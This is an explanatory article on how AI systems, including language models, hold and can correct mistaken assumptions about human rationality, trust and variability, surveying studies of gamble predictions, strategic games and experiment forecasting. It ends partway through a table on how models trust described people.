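# Correcting an AI system's mistaken beliefs about human nature

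## What does it mean for an AI system to be wrong about human nature?

AI systems that advise people, work for them or learn from them depend on assumptions about how carefully people choose, how trustworthy they are, how much they differ from one another, and what their choices reveal about what they want. Designers write some of these assumptions into a system as formulas. A language model, which learns by predicting text, absorbs others from its training data. Research on how such assumptions go wrong and how to correct them draws on machine learning, psychology and philosophy.

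Consider a choice between $45 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The toss has the higher expected value, $50, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A system that assumes people maximise expected value will predict that everyone takes the toss, but many people take the $45. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to avoid risk when the chance of a gain is moderate or large, and to seek it when the chance is small. Language models have made the same mistake as that system. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoning step by step predicted choices much closer to expected value than people's real choices were.

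The assumption also affects what the system infers from people's choices. If it assumes that people always go for the most money on average and sees a customer take the $45, it must explain the choice by some other motive, such as disapproval of gambling or the need to pay a bill of exactly $45. Both explanations may be false. *Forward prediction* means working out what a person will do from their situation and goals, while *inverse inference* means working out what a person wants or believes from what they did. Both rely on the system's *model of people*, which is whatever in the system, written in or learned, determines what it expects people to do or want. A *misspecification* is a mismatch between that model and how people really behave.

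### Assumptions written as a formula

A value-learning system tries to work out what people want and act on it. Anyone can inspect its mathematical model of people, which has two parts. The *reward function* describes numerically how much a person values each state or action. The *planner* is the process, biases included, that turns the reward function into behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) constructs planners for several biases by altering one piece of a rational decision procedure at a time. For example, changing how the person discounts the future gives a short-sighted planner, and changing what the person expects actions to lead to gives an optimistic one.

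Most systems use a simpler planner, *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often, according to the rule

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value(a))

where P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Let value be money in tens of dollars, so that the toss is worth 5 and the sure sum 4.5. With β at 0 the person chooses at random and takes the toss half the time. With β at 1 the figure is 62%, with β at 10 it is 99%, and as β grows without limit the person becomes a perfect maximiser.

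For any positive β, the formula predicts that at least half of people will choose the toss. If seven people in ten take the $45, the formula cannot reproduce their choices as long as value means dollars. A designer could change the reward function, by assuming that people value certainty for its own sake, or the planner, by assuming that people want the money and misjudge the odds. Either change could explain the choices. Deciding between them requires a *normative assumption* about what counts as a person's goal and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

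Researchers still use noisy rationality partly because it is convenient. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also reviews more principled defences, including the argument that the formula describes an agent who must spend energy to find out which option is best. But it concludes that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the algorithm as inverting a behavioural model, which links reward to behaviour. For example, a system might start with two equally likely hypotheses, that the customer cares only about money or that the customer dislikes gambling enough to value any bet at $10 less. If the customer then takes the $45, Bayes' rule makes a system that assumes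 a highly rational customer (β = 10) 99% confident in the dislike of gambling, while a system that assumes a less rational customer (β = 1) reaches only 62%.

The formula is also used in training chatbots. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a learned model of human ratings. Raters compare two answers, and the learning procedure assumes that they prefer the better one with a probability given by the noisy-rationality rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual version in effect sets β to 1. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that any fixed β treats raters' errors as uniform random noise, whereas cognitive biases push judgments systematically in one direction.

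### Assumptions absorbed from text

Most of what a language model has learned about people is not written in any formula. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how models are trained. Developers first adjust the network to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a passage. They then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a chosen dataset. One common form of fine-tuning uses human feedback. The model picks up expectations about people because text is full of people making decisions. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes mistakes and fallacies from books, news articles and blog posts, and so may leave models with a false impression of how people behave.

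Researchers have to infer this implicit model of people from its effects, which they can do in four ways. They can ask the system for a forward prediction, or describe a choice and ask for an inverse inference. They can let the system act, say as a player in an economic game, and see what assumptions about people its moves reflect. Or they can examine its *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, usually by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. They can also change the activations while the network runs to change its output, which is called *steering*.

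In a value-learning system, the forward prediction and the inverse inference come from one equation, so they must agree, but nothing guarantees this in a language model. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on stories with questions about what a character is aware of and what the character will do next. The model answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. It chose the wrong action more often than if it had guessed, since each question offered two answers and guessing would have scored about 50%. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, so part of the problem was using that information. *SimpleToM* (2024), which supplied the stories, had reported the same weakness in the leading models at the time.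 But the gap varies, and on another test it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points across three models, none of them near the current frontier.

A model's claims about people can also differ from how it acts. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the trust game, in which one player sends some of $10 to another, the amount sent is tripled, and the receiver decides how much to return. The researchers asked models how traits such as age affect people's trust or the amount they send, then had the same models play fifty invented people in the game. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B about trust in general, its ranking of age groups was the exact reverse of the ranking from its play. The two rankings mostly matched when the researchers explained the game first, and matched perfectly when they asked for dollar amounts. Fifty personas is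 a small sample, so some of this variation may be chance, but a model's answer to one question is still poor evidence of what it will do.

A model's activations can also be inconsistent with its behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, none of them about human psychology. When a persuasive prompt supplied the claim, the model used it in its tasks, but its activations still differed from those for genuine knowledge, and it often abandoned the claim when challenged. A version fine-tuned to believe a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

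All these splits probably occur because each question starts a separate computation, and training may have improved one without changing another. A model can reproduce a textbook explanation of risk aversion and still not apply it when predicting what a customer will do next.

### What "belief" can mean here

If the readings conflict, we can fairly ask whether the system believes anything about people at all. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers this theory and more demanding ones, and finds that almost all of them allow agents that run on language models to have beliefs.

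Herrmann and Levinstein are warier of behaviour as evidence. Offering bets can test a person's beliefs but not a language model's, because the model cannot collect winnings. They propose examining the model's internal representations instead, and set four requirements for one to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* means it is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* means it stays consistent when sentences are rephrased or logically combined. *Uniformity* means it works the same way across subjects, and *use* means it guides the output. Accuracy alone is not enough. An earlier probe for truth scored over 80%, but its score fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France") to the test set.

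The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to beliefs about human nature. Researchers can check a probe only against settled facts, and much of what we want to know about a system's view of people involves unsettled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this limitation and treat detecting systematically false beliefs as a later step, once a method has been shown to work on true ones.

A more practical test is whether describing a system as having beliefs helps predict what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that this helps little with early language models but works well for highly capable ones, though it grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still decline to call the states beliefs. Correction requires only a thin sense of belief, in which a belief is a state or disposition that affects what the system does and is mistaken if it is untrue.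 The second condition matters because, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) puts it, truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and an untrue belief is defective.

### People in general and one person

"People prefer a sure gain" and "this customer prefers a sure gain" are separate beliefs, and a system can be right about one and wrong about the other. The belief about the customer belongs to the *user model*, the system's representation of the particular person it is dealing with. A system typically uses a general belief as its first guess about a new user. Correcting the general belief improves that guess for every new user, but may not change a wrong belief that has become fixed about a long-standing user. When a user corrects the system about their own tastes, the correction doesn't improve its beliefs about the next user.

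The two also need separate measures. Suppose again that seven people in ten take the $45. A system that always predicts the sure sum is right about 70% of individuals, and it cannot do better without further information. But it is badly wrong about the population, because it predicts that nobody takes the toss. A system that answers "70%" is right about the population but doesn't identify which people will take the $45. The first system does better on *individual accuracy*, which is how well a system predicts what one person does. The second does better on *distributional accuracy*, which is how well it predicts the spread of responses across a population.

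### When is a claim about people mistaken?

Researchers can measure how people choose between gambles, and a system is mistaken if its predictions miss those choices by more than chance would explain. Even here, a claim has to specify which people it describes. In *The Weirdest People in the World*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009) cite a comparison in which two groups from industrialised societies avoided risk when gambling over gains and the groups from small-scale societies sought it, so the risk aversion in the opening example could be particular to some societies. They also cite a finding that 96% of research subjects in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population.

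Whether an AI system's belief about human nature is mistaken can depend on which population the belief is about. Cooperation between strangers is one example. In an experiment that Henrich and colleagues describe, four students put money into a common pot over ten rounds. The pot grew by 60%, and everyone received an equal share whatever they had put in. Players could also pay to have another player fined. In Zurich the fines stopped free-riding and cooperation held. When researchers repeated the experiment across a range of industrialised countries, players in about half the samples also paid to fine those who had given more than they themselves had given, which wiped out the benefit. Students in the United States, Britain and Australia behaved like those in Zurich. A system that expects fines to keep strangers cooperating is therefore right about these students and wrong about students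 in the places where players fined the generous. Henrich and colleagues still expect people everywhere to have a great deal in common, and point to the recognition of basic facial expressions as one well-supported case.

"People are basically good" is harder to judge true or false. *Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature* (Ni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a psychological scale of attitudes to human nature for language models and reported that the models generally lacked trust in people. Part of such an attitude is a prediction we can check, for instance that a stranger will return a lost wallet. The rest depends on what counts as good and what "nature" means, and philosophers disagree about both.

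The philosopher David Hull argued in 1986 that there is no human nature. He took a nature to be an essence, a set of inner properties that all and only the members of a kind share. Since Darwin, biologists have assigned organisms to species by ancestry, so a human who lacks speech or moral sense is still human, and the species has no essence. The usual reply is that a nature need not be an essence. Edouard Machery proposed in 2008 that human nature is the set of traits that most humans have as a result of evolution. Critics answer that this leaves out menopause, which only a minority of humans undergo, and that no one can separate evolved traits from cultural ones, since evolution and culture both contribute to every trait. Some of these critics would instead look at the pattern in which traits, including rare ones, appear across human lives.

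These views differ on what a distrustful system could be wrong about. If Hull is right, "people are good by nature" describes nothing and cannot be true or false. On Machery's account, it is partly a claim about how common certain dispositions are, which surveys and experiments can test once someone has said which dispositions count as good. If human nature is a pattern across lives, the sentence is too coarse to assess, and one would instead check whether the system expects generosity from the people who show it, in the circumstances where they do.

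## How well do language models predict what people do?

Researchers can find errors in a system's model of people without looking inside it. They ask the system to predict what people will do in a situation where people's choices are already on record, and measure the gap between the prediction and the record. They then compare both with the choices of a perfectly rational agent to find the direction of the error. Suppose a language model predicts that 95% of people will take the coin toss from the opening example, when only 30% do. The prediction is 65 percentage points too high, and because an agent that maximises expected value would always take the toss, the error is towards rationality. A single gamble is weak evidence, since the model may have misinterpreted the question. If the errors are in the same direction over thousands of gambles, the most likely cause is the system's model of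 people.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, on models from 2024. They started with 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles that at least 15 people had made five times. They dropped the problems that hid the probabilities or gave people no feedback, which left 9,831. They then asked the models to predict what one participant chose, estimate the share of participants who chose each option, or make the choice in a participant's place.

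The results were similar for all three, and the table shows the results for the first. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Choices or predictions | Correlation with maximising expected value | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
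| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's real choices | 0.48 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would maximise expected value almost perfectly, but real people were far from doing so. A rule that assumes perfect rationality, always predicting the option with the higher expected value, would correlate 0.48 with people's choices. GPT-4o and every other model except the smallest did better, so they had learned something about where people depart from expected value. Earlier researchers had shown that simple machine-learning models trained on the same collection could capture people's decisions, so there was more to learn.

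Asking for an immediate answer, without the reasoning, did not improve GPT-4 Turbo's predictions. Their correlation with expected value fell from 0.93 to 0.41, but their correlation with people's choices also fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 psychological models of choice to the immediate answers. The best fit implied that GPT-4 Turbo weighed the probabilities correctly in some cases and ignored them completely in others. People don't choose between gambles that way, so its predictions were still wrong, but in a different way.

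Two smaller results help clarify the error. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for monkeys, its answers became less rational and closer to what the human participants had chosen. GPT-4o could evidently make less rational predictions, but it did not make them for people. In a check on 1,000 decisions, repeated runs of step-by-step reasoning gave the same answer every time. In effect, the models predicted that everyone facing a given gamble would make the same choice, although people often choose differently.

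### Why human judges miss the error

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that people who read a model's predictions may not notice that they describe people who are too rational. It tested inverse inference, using 47 choices that an earlier psychological study had shown to human participants. In each, a person picks one group of sweets over others, and the observer judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes a particular sweet, X. Someone who takes X alone when they could have had two other sweets probably likes X a lot, but if X was the only thing on offer, the choice is almost no evidence of that.

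The models compared 1,081 pairs of choices, and the researchers turned their answers into rankings. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with people's ranking. In a harder version, where the items were electric shocks and the person was choosing the least bad group, the correlation was 0.87.

This result shows that GPT-4o's inferences matched other observers' judgements, but not that they were accurate, because nobody measured what the choosers really liked. In the original study, the observers' rankings of the sweets had correlated 0.98 with the predictions of a formula that assumes people choose rationally with some noise and applies Bayes' rule. People therefore interpret each other as close to rational, even though they do not choose that way themselves. GPT-4o's inferences reflected the same assumption, so they agreed with the observers'.

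Because of this agreement, anyone who checks a model by judging whether its account sounds right will miss the error. Suppose a model explains that a customer took the $45 because they disapprove of gambling. A reviewer who also expects people to have good reasons for passing up money will find that convincing and approve it. Liu and colleagues point out that many studies have relied on human impressions like this to judge how human-like models are. They suggest treating agreement with people's expectations and agreement with people's behaviour as separate goals, perhaps with separate models for each. Testing agreement with behaviour requires a record of what people did.

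### Guessing what other people will guess

A gamble involves one person and some odds, but much of what people do depends on what they expect others to do. Economists study this with a guessing game called the beauty contest. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Suppose ten people play. Two choose 50, three choose 33, two choose 22, and the others choose 67, 40 and 20. The average is 37, and two-thirds of that is 24.7, so the two players who chose 22 win.

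Economists explain such guesses by how many steps of reasoning a player takes. A player who doesn't think about the others might pick any number, and such guesses average 50. A player who expects an average of 50 takes one step and chooses 33. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33 takes a second step and chooses 22, and one more step leads to 15. A player who continues without end arrives at 0, which is the game's *equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone chooses 0, no player can do better by changing their number.

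Yet an eleventh player who chose the equilibrium answer of 0 would lose. That choice would lower the average to 33.6 and the target to 22.4, and the players who chose 22 would win again. A player who chose 15 would also lose. The right choice is 24, and finding it requires an accurate idea of how far these ten people reason, but not much depth of reasoning.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 16 versions of this game, copied from five published experiments with people. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of players and a description of the opponents, and each model answered every version 50 times. The table shows the average guesses in two versions with 18 players. The last column is calculated from the first. For example, a player who wants to win and guesses 20 must expect an average of about 30, ignoring the small effect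 of their own number.

| Player | Average guess against students | Average guess against a game theory conference | Average that the first guess implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 2.7 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.8 | 7.4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.0 | 4.1 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 5.9 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 | 37.8 | 54 |
| People in the original experiments | 36.7 | 19.0 | 55 |

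Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models, except Llama, overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are. The last column supports this, since the students' real average was 36.7 and four of the models played as if it would be lower. But it also shows that the students underestimated each other's sophistication, and that their error was larger than most of the models'. The winning number in that game was about 24.5, and GPT-4o's typical guess was closer to it than the typical student's, so a model can guess lower than people do without misjudging them.

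The results are harder to interpret because the prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model might reasonably have taken this as an instruction to imitate a student, in which case the right answer was 36.7 and Llama almost matched it. If the aim was to win, Llama was further from the target than GPT-4o or Claude. Either way, its closeness to the students was probably luck, because it guessed about the same number against game theorists, where people guessed 19. In one explanation, it chose 50 because that is the middle of the range.

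The other four models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guesses averaged 6.7 against people who had scored well on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers, and 41.9 against people who had scored badly. It also guessed higher against angry opponents (46.7) than against calm ones (18.8). The original experiments found differences in the same direction. These models partly predicted how groups of people differ, even though their baseline guesses were usually too low.

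In the two-player version of the game, players don't need to predict each other, because the lower number is always closer to two-thirds of the average and 0 can never lose. If the other player picks 30, for instance, the target is 10, which is nearer to 0 than to 30. GPT-4o averaged 24.1 in this version when its opponent was a first-year student. That is a mistake about the game, so we should be careful about treating any single guess as a measure of what a model believes about people.

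### The picture in 2026

Those models are now old. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026. It used records of economic games from players in more than 50 countries, and people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of 50 statements in a personality questionnaire.

Even the best models predicted an individual's rating correctly less than half the time, though random guessing would score only 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score when models were given only demographic details such as a person's age, gender and country, at 32.4%. It also had the highest score when they were given the person's earlier answers, at 43.1%. Claude Opus 5 was best at filling in one missing answer from the person's others, at 49.0%. No predictor could reach 100%, because people don't rate themselves identically on two occasions,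 and Huang and colleagues do not estimate the highest achievable score.

For predictions about whole populations, they measured how far, on average, the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. Even a fresh sample drawn from the same human answers would differ a little from the original, which sets a floor for this distance. The best model on each task was, on average, 4.6 times as far away as that floor. *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets that includes both moral and economic decisions, similarly reports that the best models simulate people with "meaningful but modest" fidelity.

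Huang and colleagues also had the models play the guessing game against recorded human players. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions. If each session has one winner, the average player wins 17% of the time in a group of six and 5% in a group of twenty. Huang and colleagues report neither the group sizes nor a win rate for people, so we can use the results to rank the models but not to conclude that they play worse than a typical person.

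The clearest error in these results is that the models' predictions vary less than people's answers. Huang and colleagues compared the standard deviations of the two over nine tasks. For six general-purpose models that ranked near the top, the standard deviation was between 0.53 and 0.70 of the human one. If people's choices on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, these models' predictions would have one of about 11 to 14. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate of the six about the average person and had the narrowest spread. Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 0.93.

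The less a model knows about each person, the more its best guesses will bunch together, so a narrow spread of predictions does not prove that the model believes people are alike. As the $45 example showed, a predictor that cannot tell people apart does best by giving the same answer for everyone, even if it knows the true split exactly.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues asked each model one question about the population, to be answered by writing out the whole distribution. Most general-purpose models became more accurate. On the rating task with only demographic details, GPT-5.6 Sol's distance from the real answers fell from 0.88 to 0.39 of a point, where the floor was 0.26. So the models have information about a good part of the missing variety but do not use it when they predict or imitate one person at a time. Running a model a thousand times to simulate a thousand people will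 still produce a crowd that is too uniform.

### Do reasoning models make larger errors?

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning shifted models' predictions of people's choices towards the option with the highest expected value. Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before they answer, and these models might be worse at predicting what people do.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. Among the leading models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose almost exactly as a payoff maximiser would, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The conversational models' correlations with the maximiser were below 0.5. For people the correlation was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise their payoff.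 No leading model chose much like people did, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with them. By comparing open models that differed in their training, the researchers traced the difference between reasoning and conversational models to training in mathematical reasoning.

When the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, every leading model chose more like people and less like a maximiser. The change was large for conversational models and moderate for reasoning models. People's own choices came closer to the maximiser's. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact correlations may not hold for others.

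These results show how the models themselves choose, which is not evidence of how they expect people to choose. An economist who always maximises expected value can still know that most people don't. Ge and colleagues asked each model to pick a gamble but never asked what a person would pick. In 2024 the distinction made little difference. When Liu and colleagues asked both questions, they got nearly the same answers. GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, and its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94.

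By 2026, language models were better at predicting people's choices than at making similar choices themselves. When asked to play the one-round games in BehaviorBench, GPT-5.6 Sol made moves that were 24.9 points away from people's on a 100-point scale, and Claude Opus 5's were 26.7 points away. When the models were asked how the population plays, the distances fell to 6.5 and 8.9. In one game, the player divides $100 with a stranger who has no say. All nine proprietary models were exactly the same distance from people in that game, as they would be if each had chosen the same amount every time.

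The guessing game shows the effect of reasoning more directly. In the one-round version, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra were both 35.5 points away from people, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 34.7 away. For a player who always answers 0, this distance equals people's average guess, which is usually in the mid-thirties, so these models were probably giving the equilibrium answer of 0 nearly every time. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, was 25.1 away. The instructions did not say who the other players were, and 0 is a sensible choice against copies of oneself. The results still suggest that the models default to the equilibrium answer when they aren't told they are playing against people.

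The table compares GPT-4.1 with two later reasoning models from the same company on four of the BehaviorBench measures.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing-game sessions won against people | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| Average error on a player's next move in repeated games (0–100 scale) | 18.1 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| Questionnaire answers predicted from demographics | 29.2% | 29.6% | 32.4% |
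| Distance between described and real play in one-round games (0–100 scale) | 9.7 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

The reasoning models did worse than GPT-4.1 on the first two rows, where the model acts as the player. It either plays to win, or sees a person's earlier moves as if they were its own and says what it would do next. On the last two rows, where the model answers as a described person or describes the population, the reasoning models did at least as well as GPT-4.1. This fits the gap from the previous section between knowing a character's state of mind and predicting the character's behaviour. However, the three models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and Claude Opus 5 won 16% of its guessing games, so not all recent systems share this weakness.

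*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that models that reason before answering maximised expected gains when the task gave them no explicit instructions, but were also better than other models at reproducing the direction in which emotions shift people's choices. Together, these studies suggest that reasoning changes a model's default behaviour more than it changes what the model has learned about people. A designer who wants predictions of human behaviour should therefore ask for them explicitly and specify that the people in question are human.

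People and language models can perform equally well on a task but approach it differently. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that people and reasoning models did about equally well in an experiment where participants gathered clues and then made a choice. People gathered clues almost optimally but lost accuracy when they drew conclusions from them. In the eight reasoning models, longer reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from poor gathering by only 3.0. A model that assumed people share its weaknesses would therefore predict mistakes at the wrong stage.

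### Depth of reasoning and the error's direction

Language models can also understate how much people vary in strategic games, where people differ in how many steps they think ahead. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the guessing game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Each size settled on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. The largest model answered 44.4 (two-thirds of two-thirds of 100) at every setting.

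Researchers often try to create variety by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Teo found that this only spread the answers around the same number, without producing some players who think one step ahead and others who think two. Mixing models of different sizes and settings worked better. On Teo's measure of relative spread, a single configuration scored 0.109 and the mixture 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

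Teo also ran the common-pot game from the previous section without its fines. People started by giving about half of their 20 tokens, then gave an average of 0.91 fewer each round. The models' average contribution instead rose slightly at every model size. When Teo told the largest model what others had given, it responded about as much as people do, but not while playing the game round by round. The paper is a single-author working draft on small models, and Teo notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round.

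Teo offers an explanation in a second paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). People lack the time and memory to work out a game completely, so they take shortcuts that produce regular departures from the theoretical answer. A language model has been trained on textbooks that give the theoretical answer, and can retrieve it without needing those shortcuts. If this is right, the error should be largest in famous games and take a different form in unfamiliar ones. This prediction still needs to be tested.

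This explanation doesn't fit the results on cooperation well. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the textbook answer for a single round is to betray. Teo's review of earlier studies includes one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Other studies in the review found that models divided money more equally than people do. The models in these games were nicer than people, so the general error isn't too much rationality. Fine-tuning on human ratings may be one cause, since it rewards answers that people approve of, and people approve of sharing. Again, most of these results concern how the models themselves played, not how they predicted people would play.

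Games against people come closer to testing what models expect of people, but the evidence from them is mixed. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. No division is best against every opponent, so a player has to anticipate how others tend to divide their troops. *Not Yet* (2026) reported tournaments in which people did better than language models. Many of the models' divisions followed simple, stereotyped patterns, while people more often used moderately complex rules of thumb that suited their opponents. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* found that leading models can show deeper strategic behaviour than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The results may differ because repeated play gives a player many rounds of evidence about one opponent,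 while a player in a single round of Blotto has only a general idea of people to go on.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Some researchers have reached a much more favourable conclusion about models' knowledge of people, most prominently Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 simulated how samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and its predicted effects correlated 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, whose results the model could not have read, far above the 0.61 that GPT-4o achieved on gambles.

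The two kinds of test measure different things. The result of an experiment is usually a difference between groups. Suppose a charity sends half its supporters a plain letter and the other half a letter about one named child, and 30% of the first group and 36% of the second donate. A model that predicts 50% and 56% overestimates both donation rates by 20 points, but it gets the 6-point difference between the letters exactly right, because an error that is the same for both groups cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

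Forecasting an effect also requires only group averages, which BehaviorBench found to be the strong point of general-purpose models. The model doesn't have to predict which supporters will donate. A correlation across many experiments can also be high when a model ranks the effects correctly but gets their sizes wrong. If every predicted effect were twice the true one, the correlation would still be perfect.

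The subject matter probably helps too. Survey experiments often test how a message changes people's opinions, and language models are trained on many messages and people's reactions to them. A gamble, by contrast, has a best answer that a model can calculate, and doing so makes its prediction differ from what people do.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a related objection in its title. Simulated answers can closely resemble real ones and still give the wrong effect, so a model needs to be tested on both. In the charity example, a model might predict that 33% of each group donate. It would get the overall rate of giving right but miss the difference between the groups, which is all the experiment was meant to measure.

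Training can make language models better at predicting how groups of people respond. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and fine-tuned models on them. In studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than the original model's and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

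Errors on gambles can still matter despite the good forecasts, because they cancel only if they are equal in both groups of an experiment. Suppose an experimenter offers one group a choice between $45 and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, and offers another group $49 or the same toss. If a model predicts that everyone will choose the option with the higher average payoff, it will predict no difference between the groups, because the toss is worth $50 on average, more than either sum. But some people who would have gambled at $45 will probably take the $49. If the experimenter offers the second group $51 instead, the model will predict that everyone in it takes the money, when some people will still prefer to gamble.

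## How do wrong beliefs about people change decisions that affect them?

An AI system's beliefs about a person affect that person through the system's decisions. The system predicts what the person wants or will do, uses that prediction to rank its options, and takes the top-ranked one. A wrong prediction therefore affects the person only if it changes which option the system takes.

Suppose a lender's system decides on loans of $1,000. The lender earns $200 in interest if the borrower repays and loses the $1,000 if not, so lending pays only when the chance of repayment is above 83%. If an applicant has a 99% chance of repaying and the system estimates 85%, the applicant still gets the loan despite the large error. If another applicant has an 85% chance and the system estimates 82%, the much smaller error leads the system to refuse the loan. The lender is unlikely to discover this second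 error, because an applicant who was refused can't show that they would have repaid.

If a system decides how much to lend, and not just whether to lend, almost every error affects the applicant, since a slightly lower estimate of their reliability means a slightly smaller loan. A system can also predict people perfectly and still rank its options badly. A video service may predict exactly what a user will click on, but clicks are a poor guide to what it should recommend if the user regrets them.

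### Deciding whom to trust

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) measured how much five models from OpenAI and Google trusted people described in writing. In four scenarios, the models chose how much money to lend a friend starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's nonprofit, how many days to travel with a trip instructor, and how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. In the fifth, they filled in a questionnaire about their trust in a senior manager.

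Each description made the person sound high or low in competence, benevolence (goodwill towards others) and integrity (keeping to good principles). It also gave the person's age (20, 40 or 60), gender and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). Each scenario had 144 descriptions, and the study ran each one 12 times on every model, for a total of 43,200 simulations. About 1,000 people answered the same questions online, roughly 200 for each scenario.

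The models and the people also rated the person on the three traits. The table shows how strongly these ratings correlated with trust. For the models, it gives the lowest and highest of the five correlations.

| Scenario | Competence: models | Competence: people | Benevolence: models | Benevolence: people | Integrity: models | Integrity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | 0.45 to 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 to 0.75 | 0.73 |
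| Loan | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Trip instructor | 0.40 to 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.51 to 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.86 | 0.43 |

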